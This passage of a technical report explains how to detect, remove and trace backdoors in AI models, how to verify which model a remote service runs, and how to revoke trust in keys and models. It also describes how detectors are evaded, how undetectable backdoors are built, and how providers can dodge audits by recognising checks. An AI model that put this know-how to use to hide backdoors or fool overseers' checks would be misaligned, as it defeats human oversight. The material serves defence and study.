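| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and prompts related to the trigger | Ranked related prompts well above chance in all 8 backdoored models | Ranks prompts, gives no verdict on the model |
| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | 0 of 6 clean models |

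Microsoft's detection rate of 88% for fixed replies is good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft also tested the scanner only on language models, so the supermarket chain can't use the result to judge how well the scanner would work on its vision model.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they trained. They suggest combining the scanner with their own method, which can strengthen this evidence.

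The token look-up was tested on an easier task than a real auditor would face. Hughes and colleagues put the trigger into a list with about 24,000 random tokens and tried each one on about 150 prompts, a total of 3.6 million tests per model. Trying every ordered pair from that list would mean about 576 million candidates. A token's first-place ranking was also sometimes meaningless. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label too. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to search for the trigger, found other strings that made the models misbehave but never the trigger itself.

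Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of its base model and measuring how strongly the changes act on each token. Clean fine-tuned models show which changes are normal. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It can't work for a model trained from scratch, because there is no base model. The 14 successes were all on small models.

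The method also failed against attackers who knew about it. Khilar added the detector's score to the training goal as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The detector then missed the trigger in both designs and at every penalty strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. A published detector is therefore less reliable against attackers who know how it works.

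### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect, however good the detectors become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell rejected customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few cents.

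In one construction, the company hides a digital signature check in the model. If h(x) is the honest model's yes-or-no answer to application x, the backdoored model gives

- the opposite of h(x), if the last digits of x contain a valid signature on the rest of x
- h(x) in every other case

The company can produce such signatures with its private key. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. This construction works for any model, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), someone who inspects the weights can easily discover the signature check. The method also works better on data that arrives as a file than on pictures from a shop camera, where noise would probably spoil the signature.

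The other construction withstands inspection of the weights. It uses models built on random Fourier features, which transform the input with a table of random numbers and then train a simple classifier on the result. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a pattern. The company can then use the key to this pattern to change the model's answer on any application by altering the application slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on related problems.

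This proof of undetectable backdoors covers only simple networks with one layer of random features, which are very different from a modern language model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the lattice-based construction somebody without the key can efficiently find even stronger misleading inputs, so the company would have little to sell.

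Bogdanov and colleagues offer a stronger result for deep networks. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, any test for telling their backdoored models from honest ones beats guessing by at most √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor's owner can change any input substantially while barely changing the output. But the result requires that the first layer be a fixed table of random numbers that shrinks the data, that later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range.

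Other work has moved closer to models that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) addresses pre-trained deep image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still far too slow to be practical.

These theorems are compatible with the detectors' successes because, as Khilar notes, the theorems concern an attacker who constructs the weights directly, while the detectors mostly look for behaviour that a model learned from poisoned examples. An outsider who plants documents on the web can't choose the weights, as a dishonest publisher can, so detection has a better chance against the outsider. A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence that the training data wasn't poisoned than that the publisher is honest.

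### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To explain how one might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from 0 when it reaches some limit, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

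a = x + u  
b = y − u  
answer = a + b

The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if P makes no mistake. An attacker may have corrupted P's answer for x + y, but the user never asks P for that sum directly. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely.

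The researchers extend this idea to some machine-learning tasks, again without the defender needing the weights. But the true relationship between inputs and answers must be close to a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that this holds for recognising theft in a picture, so the method gives the supermarket chain no guarantee.

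More general treatments are not guaranteed to work against an unknown backdoor. The owner can add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers, but must know how much the backdoor changes an input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. Further training can also fail to remove a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed with their signature-based backdoors.

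Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of their backdoored models. Removing half the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, reduced the success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were more persistent, and their success rate rose when the researchers removed 90% of the model.

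*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing backdoors that appear after quantization by using task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding or subtracting sets of weight changes. This method addresses only that type of backdoor, so the owner would still have to consider the others.

### What a record of data and training adds

A signed provenance claim can identify the data and process used to make a model, but it won't reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens. The publisher may have collected them unknowingly and described the data truthfully.

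The record becomes more useful once somebody finds a trigger. If a detector produces the word "ledger", a publisher that kept an exact copy of the training data can search it for that word. CoSAI notes that auditors can follow signed claims back to a compromised data source or training step. Auditors can also use the claims to identify other models that used the same data, including ones that no detector has flagged. A record of who could change the data or run the training reduces the number of suspects.

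Verified training, in which the trainer proves that it ran an agreed method on agreed data, would provide stronger evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss it as a defence against the backdoors they devised, and point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

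Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training alone. It suits a customer that already has the data and method and only needs somebody else's computers. The supermarket chain, however, is paying the publisher for its expertise, including its choice of data. If that data contains poisoned pictures, the proof will correctly show that the publisher trained the model on them.

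## How a user can check which model a remote service is running

The supermarket chain can check a model it downloads by hashing the file, but it never receives the file for a model that runs on a remote service. Suppose the manager's agent, which is investigating the losses at shop 12, sends its questions to a language model with 70 billion weights that a cloud provider runs. The chain pays for that model by name and gets text back. The provider could answer with an 8-billion-weight model instead and send the same invoice.

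According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider might substitute a smaller or quantized model to save memory and computing, and a provider whose servers are overloaded may send requests to whichever version is free. A user can't detect the swap from the credentials described so far. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a workload identity authenticates the container a program runs in but not what is inside it, and that a model card, the developer's published description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that a service runs the model described.

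### What audits have found

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints, meaning addresses at which a company offers one particular model. Nine companies ran them, and all offered versions of Meta's Llama. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves and compare. Eleven endpoints gave statistically different answers. All of Perplexity's failed, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo is. All of Together AI's passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.)

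A company could fail the test by swapping the model, but also by compressing the weights, adding a watermark or setting up the software wrongly. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect the answers.

Resellers are harder to hold to account. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 where the developer doesn't offer it, without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and audited eight models on each of three services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a few crafted questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked like a different model from the one advertised. One seller's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

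LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce 0.7 failures on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution. Careless routing, or a tool that confuses closely related models, may explain some of these mismatches.

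A service that matches the right model can still perform much worse than the official one. Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three sellers, but it answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Gao and colleagues collected about ten answers per prompt from each endpoint and from the genuine model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculated

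difference = (average similarity among reference answers) + (average similarity among service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If these averages were 12, 14 and 9, the difference would be 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. An auditor can test whether 8 is large by shuffling the answers between the groups a thousand times and recalculating the difference each time. If few shuffles produce a difference of 8 or more, the models probably differ. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

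A provider can defeat this test by substituting another model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, the test did no better than chance. Simpler checks were even less reliable. A hidden instruction can make a model give a false name when asked what it is, and classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals by their text were right about half the time. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even with all randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the answers from the researchers' own copy of the model.

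Honest providers also choose different settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several recent tests for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, which makes an honest change of settings look like a switch to another model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by separating changes that affect every answer from changes that affect only a few:

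1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising it finds each token.
2. It subtracts the surprise the model would expect and divides the total by its standard deviation. This gives each answer a score z.
3. It chooses the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average closest to zero. Honest settings mostly shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect.
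4. It counts the answers that still have z above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The auditor sets the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 different configurations, rather than by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, plus two to eight minutes of GPU time. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that seemed honest from their documentation and a short test. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one experiment the audit never detected the substitute, even with twice as many requests. That substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own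 platform and writing long answers. The researchers also adapted two earlier tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, and adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. After that adjustment, the tests detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT-5. Other tests need only the service and a trusted reference. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which of several equivalent tools an agent picks. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested, but *CertClaim* warns that a new system prompt could change those choices. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts, but has tested this only on routes set up for the purpose. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning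 summaries that some services display.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) address the looser question of whether one model was derived from another. They compare the first token each model gives on random prompts, using unrelated models as a baseline. The method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. It would not help a customer who wants the original model and gets a fine-tuned copy, and the researchers mainly tested it on models whose developers weren't trying to evade it.

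### Checking values from inside the model

A provider that cooperates can also return data from inside the model. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states, which differ from model to model. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider compresses the last layer's hidden states into about 4 KB and sends them with the answer. A small program on the user's side then uses them to solve a simple task, such as working out which words the prompt contained. A trusted platform has trained this program only on hidden states from the right model, so it should fail on those from any other model.

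The check takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. On average it wrongly rejected the right model 3.49% of the time, and it accepted smaller substitutes less than 3% of the time. Against the simplest form of the check, though, an attacker could calculate numbers that passed 99.9% of the time without running any language model. SVIP therefore builds a secret into the task and keeps it from the provider. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) argue in *TOPLOC* that a provider could get the secret by signing up as a customer. The check also doesn't prove by itself that the same model wrote the answer, because the hidden states describe the prompt.

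TOPLOC needs no secret, but the verifier must have the same weights as the provider. For every 32 tokens of the answer, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden states, along with their positions. TOPLOC uses large values because rounding differences between GPUs mostly affect small ones. The 128 pairs determine a polynomial with 128 two-byte coefficients. With two more bytes for decoding, the record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth the size of the full hidden states.

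The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares the values. It can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one, so checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it, according to *INTELLECT-2* (2025). While training a model, that project used TOPLOC to check work from computers it did not control.

To allow for rounding, the comparison accepts different exponents in up to 38 of the 128 values. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28. When the researchers secretly instructed the model to praise tacos in every reply, at least 67 differed. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect small changes to the prompt or slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

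A cheating provider can also get around it by generating the answer with a small model, then running the large model once over the finished text to produce a valid record. *DiFR* (2025) adds a check on how the provider picked each token. This check reliably detects wrong settings from a sample of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the provider and verifier must use the same random seed. A companion check on the model's internal values can detect small quantization errors from a single token.

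### How many answers to check

Checking every answer would take hardware that the chain was trying not to buy, so it may prefer to check a random sample. If a fraction f of all answers is false and the chain checks n of them,

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of answers are false, the chance of catching at least one with 60 checks is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are false, the chain needs 299 checks to reach the same probability. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the traffic, so 60 checks work about as well for a million answers as for ten thousand.

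The formula assumes that a check never makes a mistake. If each check recognised only half of the false answers, 60 checks would have a 78% chance of catching one. Wrongly failing honest answers is just as much of a problem. At SVIP's rate of 3.49%, an honest provider would fail at least one of 60 checks about 88% of the time, so the chain would have to base its verdict on the share of failures instead of the first one. Sun and colleagues calculate that with both error rates below 5%, 30 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a wrong verdict below one in 100,000.

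The calculation also assumes that the checked answers are false as often as the rest. A provider that recognises a check can answer it with the genuine model and keep using the cheap one for everything else. If it recognises 90% of the checks, f among the checked answers drops from 5% to 0.5%, and 60 checks detect the substitution only 26% of the time. If it recognises all of them, no number of checks will detect it.

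It can be easy for a provider to recognise a check. Cai and colleagues describe providers that compare incoming prompts with public benchmarks or watch for repeated prompts, which the test from Gao and colleagues sends by design. The chain can avoid this by choosing which of its ordinary requests to check after the answers have arrived, so that the provider has to produce its evidence before it can know which answers will be checked.

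### Recording first and checking later

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, apply this order to closed models, whose weights the customer may not see. Their system, AFTUNE, covers both fine-tuning and answering. For an answer, it works like this:

1. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks. While the model answers, it saves the values that pass from one block to the next.
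2. It sends the customer digests of these values, so it can't change them afterwards.
3. The customer picks a block.
4. A TEE at the provider's site loads that block's weights and inputs, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved output.
5. The customer learns whether the block passed. The weights stay with the provider.

A TEE too small to hold the whole model can check it block by block. If the provider used a different model throughout, checking almost any block should reveal the substitution. If the provider tampered with only one block out of eight, checking one block at random has a one-in-eight chance of detecting it.

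The comparison has to allow for rounding errors, which leaves room for an attack. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the permitted error was large enough to hide changes to the saved values that altered the model's answer. AFTUNE therefore needs at least 32-bit numbers to check answers, but many services avoid these because they take more memory. Recording slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11–36%, depending on block size.

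AFTUNE can show that an answer came from the weights whose digest the provider published, but not that those weights are the model the provider advertises. If the model is open, a user can check this by comparing the digest with the developer's. If it is closed, the user has to trust the provider about which model it is, and AFTUNE mainly shows that the model hasn't changed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

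A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. After each answer, it generates a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights, and it should be infeasible to construct a false one.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proof. The provider has to express the whole model as simple arithmetic and prove every step, and Ong and colleagues note that this translation can also make the model's answers worse. They report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 986 seconds to prove one step of Llama-2-13B. Each new token needs another step, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. In 2026 Jin and colleagues reported that proving with leading systems was still thousands of times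 more demanding than running the model, and took up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-weight model. That is too slow for a chatbot, though a customer might accept the delay for a single decision by a small model.

### Hardware evidence for a particular answer

Remote attestation identifies the software in a TEE but not the model, unless that software also checks the digest of the weights when it loads them. The software can tie the evidence to one answer by including a digest of the question and answer in the signed evidence, much as proof of execution does on small devices. A reseller could forward this evidence, but if it altered the answer, the digest would no longer match.

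Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 GPU and measured about 15% lower throughput in a TEE when it handled one request at a time, but less than 3% lower when it handled 64 at a time. They consider TEEs the most robust of the methods they reviewed, provided that companies offer them.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (API-TAIL) | The answers and the genuine weights | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus GPU time | Close relatives of the model, rare swaps |
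| SVIP | A cooperating provider, a trusted platform and a secret | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt | A provider that learns the secret |
| TOPLOC | A cooperating provider and the same weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one run over the text | A small model writing text that the large one only processes |
| AFTUNE | The provider's records and a TEE | 11–36% slower fine-tuning | Tampering in blocks that nobody checks |
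| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | Up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-weight model | Committed weights that aren't the advertised ones |
| TEE evidence tied to the answer | Suitable hardware and known software | About 3–15% lower throughput | Physical attacks on the chip |

### Proving that a safety filter ran

Customers may care more about what happened to an answer before they saw it than about which model wrote it. Suppose a supplier offers the chain an agent that answers shoppers' questions, and promises that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false replies, checks everything the agent writes. The supplier won't reveal how the agent works, so the chain can't inspect the agent to see whether the filter is there.

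*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the supplier can prove this part alone. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, which measures it. The program then loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure, and passes all the agent's messages through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a digest of the question and the reply. The chain compares the measurement with one it has computed from the public code.

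The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's servers. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the signed evidence and the reply a hundred times each, and verification failed every time. The guardrail and the agent took 25–38% longer with the TEE, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the whole program had to fit in protected memory.

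A valid proof shows that this version of the filter processed this reply, but not that the reply is safe. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test data. Since the filter is public, a dishonest supplier can also experiment with it until the agent's harmful replies get through. And if the public program has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent may be able to bypass the filter.

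In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, both ran outside the TEE on remote services that the program reached over the internet. The program can check each service's certificate to confirm it has reached the right company, but neither the certificate nor the signed evidence shows which model the company used to answer.

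## How trust is withdrawn

Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key, credential, machine or model before it would otherwise expire. Suppose the publisher learns that somebody poisoned the training pictures for its vision model. Every gateway that runs the model still has a matching digest and a valid signature, because neither depends on what the publisher learns after releasing the model. The publisher has to announce that the model is bad, and each gateway has to receive the announcement and act on it.

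### Revoked certificates that still work

A certificate authority has two ways to announce that it has revoked a certificate. It can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of its revoked certificates and the date the next list is due. It can also answer queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). An answer is usually more current than a list, but the machine checking the certificate needs a working connection to the authority each time it asks.

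If no answer arrives, the gateway can refuse the certificate, but then an outage at the authority also stops the shop's flags. It can instead accept the certificate, which engineers call failing open. Most OCSP software fails open, according to *Intent to End OCSP Service*, a notice from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. An attacker who can use a stolen certificate against the gateway can usually block its query too, so a gateway that fails open would accept the stolen certificate. *The Slow Death of OCSP*, quoted on Let's Encrypt's forum, says that browsers either skip the check or run it in a way that brings no security benefit.

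Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because the authority could see from each query which website a particular internet address was visiting. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. A list also suits the shop better, because the gateway can fetch it overnight and consult it when the connection is down, though it won't include any revocations made after the fetch.

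### Letting credentials expire

ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, admits that certificate revocation "doesn't work very well". It therefore introduced certificates that last only six days and don't include an address for downloading a list of revoked certificates or querying a certificate's status.

A thief who copies a private key can use it only until the certificate expires, unless they can also renew the certificate. If the theft is equally likely at any moment of the certificate's life, the thief has half of that life left on average. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has scheduled a series of cuts to the lifetime of public web certificates. The first four rows of the table use the dates given for that schedule by DigiCert, a certificate authority.

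| Certificate | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Web, issued before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| Web, issued from 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| Web, issued from 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| Web, issued from 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt, short-lived | 6 days | 3 days |
| SPIFFE workload identity, default | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

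An authority may also rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain name. The same ballot cuts how long it may do so from 398 days to 10 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*), so somebody who has sold a name can't keep getting new certificates for it for another year.

These limits apply only to certificates for public websites. The supermarket chain's own authority can still issue ten-year certificates to its gateways, but then it needs a working revocation list.

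Short lifetimes also don't stop a thief who controls the machine, because the machine keeps requesting new certificates and the thief gets those too. The chain has to delete the upload program's registration from its SPIRE server, which then stops signing certificates for the program, although the thief's last certificate works for up to another hour.

Access tokens have the same weakness. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it. If the chain dismisses the manager at ten o'clock and the agent's token expires at eleven, the agent can keep using the manager's authority to read records for another hour.

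The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has published a set of shared signals for such cases. The chain's login system sends each subscribed service a signed message that the manager's session is over. The service then ends the session and refuses the tokens that depend on it. This can take seconds, but only for services that subscribe, are online and can match tokens to that session. For other services, access ends only when the token expires.

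### Vulnerable firmware and leaked attestation keys

Once a fix for vulnerable firmware exists, a verifier can raise its minimum version within minutes, but the fix may take months to develop. Google told AMD about the insecure hash in its processors in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. Until then, verifiers had no patched version to require.

Operators then have to install the fix. Suppose a cloud provider has 200 servers, and 180 of them have the new firmware after a week. If the verifier raises the minimum firmware version it accepts now, the other 20 servers stop receiving work, although probably nobody has attacked them. If it waits another week, those 20 servers stay vulnerable to attack in the meantime. A customer with sensitive data can raise the minimum early and use only the 180 updated servers.

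A verifier also has to prevent a vulnerable machine from falsely reporting the new version number. AMD's SEV-SNP processors sign evidence with a key derived from the firmware's version numbers and a secret in the chip. Old firmware can't compute the key for a newer version, so it can't sign evidence that it has the fix.

Leaked attestation keys are harder to deal with, because whoever holds one can put any approved version number into forged evidence. Somebody has to notice the leak, the manufacturer has to revoke that chip's certificate, and every verifier has to fetch the revocation. Attacks on the memory bus let a thief extract the key from their own server, which gives nobody else a reason to investigate. Evidence from the same chip appearing in two data centres may be a clue. A relying party that accepts only listed processors can remove the chip from its list without waiting for the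 manufacturer.

A device may also need to stop trusting a key from the company that updates it. If a thief steals the key that signs the gateway's firmware, the gateway has to reject firmware signed with that key the next time it starts. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes a device that leaves the factory with several public keys and a table of which ones have been revoked. Only the startup code can change the table. The number of keys is fixed, so with four keys the maker can revoke three, but revoking the fourth would leave the gateway unable to accept any firmware.

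### Revoking models instead of keys

Short lifetimes work for credentials because a program can get a new certificate every hour. A model's signature has to last, and a Sigstore signature stays valid after its certificate expires. The certificate's expiry therefore never withdraws the model, and the publisher and the chain need another way to do so.

Sigstore's developers advise people to revoke artifacts (finished files or sets of files, such as the vision model) rather than keys. Suppose the publisher has signed 40 good models with one ordinary key, and a thief uses that key to sign a bad one. If the gateways stop trusting the key, they reject all 41 models, and the publisher has to re-sign the 40 good ones. Revoking one of Sigstore's one-time keys would achieve little. The publisher can instead search the transparency log for everything its account signed and tell users which digests to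 refuse. Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* says that without such a log, a company may have to revoke everything tied to a signature because it can't identify the bad file.

The bad model's signature stays mathematically valid, so the gateway has to reject the model under its own policy. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to recovering from a stolen account, gives an example program that compares a file's digest with a short list of forbidden digests and verifies the signature only if the digest isn't listed.

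If a thief can log in as the publisher, the gateways have to stop accepting that account until its owner has recovered it. The advice about keys doesn't apply here, because the thief gets a new certificate with every login and can keep signing models that aren't yet on a deny list. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves account recovery to the login provider.

Operators need to know what a particular deny list does. Peryx's *Digest revocations*, the manual for a server that distributes software packages, explains that revoking a digest stops the server from delivering the file but doesn't delete stored copies or clear outside caches. The manual contrasts this with a "yank" on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, after which a user who has pinned the exact version can still get it. Pinning protects the chain when a stranger changes a model, but it can also keep the chain on a version the publisher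 has withdrawn.

An attacker can also easily evade a deny list by changing one unimportant bit in the weights, which gives the model a new digest but leaves its behaviour the same. *Notary V2*, a proposal for withdrawing signatures, considers a signed allow list as an alternative. The publisher lists the digests it still trusts, removes one to revoke it, and has to update the list for every new release. An allow list is probably the better choice for a gateway that runs two or three models, since the altered copy wouldn't be on it. A hub with millions of models from strangers can't approve each one in advance, so it has to rely on a deny list.

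### Stopping an attacker from replaying an old list

An intruder on the network can't forge the publisher's list without its key, but can keep sending the gateway last week's edition, on which the bad model is still approved. The signature on that edition is genuine. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for distributing software updates, prevents this with four kinds of signed file:

- The **root** file contains the public keys for all four files and the number of signatures each one needs.
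- The **targets** file contains the digests of the approved models.
- The **snapshot** file contains the current version number of the targets file.
- The **timestamp** file contains the version number and usually the digest of the current snapshot file. It expires soon, for example after a day.

The gateway first updates its root file. It then fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. Next it fetches the snapshot file that the timestamp file identifies, and then the targets file with the version number listed in the snapshot. It downloads a model only after these steps, and then compares the model's digest with the approved one.

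Suppose the publisher removes the bad model in version 15 of the targets file. If the gateway has received version 15 and the intruder offers version 14, a rollback attack, the gateway rejects it because version numbers may not go down. If the gateway has received only version 14, the intruder can try to keep it there by sending the same old files every day, which is a freeze attack. But the timestamp file eventually expires, and the intruder can't sign a new one. The gateway can then detect that its information is out of date, though not that the model is bad.

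The expiry check relies on the gateway's clock. Anyone who can set that clock back can make an expired timestamp file look current, so the gateway should get the time from a source it can verify. TUF governs only downloads, so a gateway with a current targets file will keep running a bad model from its own disk unless the chain adds a rule to stop any model no longer listed in that file.

Keys can be stolen in TUF too, so the holders of its root keys can replace them. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. If three of five holders have to sign, a thief with two keys can't take over, and the other three holders can remove the stolen keys. Sigstore distributes its own keys through TUF, and its *Security model* describes five keyholders from different companies and universities.

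### What a takedown leaves behind

When a hub disables a malicious model, people can no longer download it there, but those who already have a copy keep it. After finding the five malicious models on Hugging Face, Düzgün therefore told anyone who had downloaded one to scan their GGUF files and look for traces of the malware on their computers. The hub can't easily pass this advice on to them, because people can download most public models without an account.

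Mirrors, which are other sites that keep copies, also have to remove the model themselves. Comparing digests helps them find exact copies, as it did with the one on Ollama. It doesn't help with derived models. Suppose three people fine-tune a bad model, and a volunteer then converts the original and the three new versions into four compressed formats each:

1 original + 3 fine-tuned models + 4 × 4 compressed copies = 20 models

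All 20 models have different digests, so a deny list with only the original's digest misses the other 19. If everybody signed a link to the model they started from, the hub could follow those links and examine all 20. It would still need to test each one, because fine-tuning and compression can change how a model behaves. Most volunteers don't sign their models, so in practice the hub has to look for similar names, descriptions or weights.

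If someone steals a publisher's paid model, the publisher can refuse to give the thief's gateway any more updates or keys. But Oesch and colleagues point out that revocation can't recall weights the thief has already extracted.

### How long a gateway keeps trusting a bad model

The exposure window is the time between a component going bad and the last relying party refusing it. It can't be longer than the sum of three delays:

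exposure window ≤ detection time + publication time + longest refresh interval

Detection time runs until somebody discovers the problem. Publication time runs from then until the new list is available. The refresh interval is the time between two successful downloads of the list. If the publisher discovers the bad vision model after 48 hours, takes 2 hours to publish a new list, and every gateway downloads the list once a day, the bound is

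48 + 2 + 24 = 74 hours

If shop 12 loses its internet connection for ten days just after downloading the old list, its refresh interval is 240 hours, and the bound becomes

48 + 2 + 240 = 290 hours

The other shops are still safe after 74 hours. In the online discussion of *PEP 761*, a plan to change how the Python project signs its software, one participant notes that no signing mechanism can discover new revocations while offline, so better signatures would not help shop 12.

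The bound assumes that gateways act on a new list as soon as they have it. Intermediate copies of the list also add delay. If the gateways download the list from the chain's own server, which fetches the publisher's list once a day, a new list may be delayed by up to a day at each stage, and the bound rises to 98 hours.

Downloading the list every hour instead of every day would reduce the first example from 74 hours to 51. This is worthwhile against an attack noticed within days. For a backdoor that stays hidden for a year, the bound is 8,760 + 2 + 24 = 8,786 hours, and hourly downloads would reduce it by only 23 hours. Finding the backdoor sooner would reduce it much more.

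### Keys on a lease

A revocation list works only if the message arrives. Microsoft's renewable lease reverses this, so that the gateway loses access unless a message arrives. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. The gateway sends the publisher's key service fresh evidence of the software it is running.
2. The service checks the evidence against the approved state and checks that nobody has withdrawn the model.
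3. If both checks pass, it gives the gateway's protected hardware a decryption key that is valid for 72 hours.
4. The gateway repeats this every day. If a renewal fails, it can keep using the key until the 72 hours are over.
5. After that, the protected hardware deletes the key and the decrypted weights.

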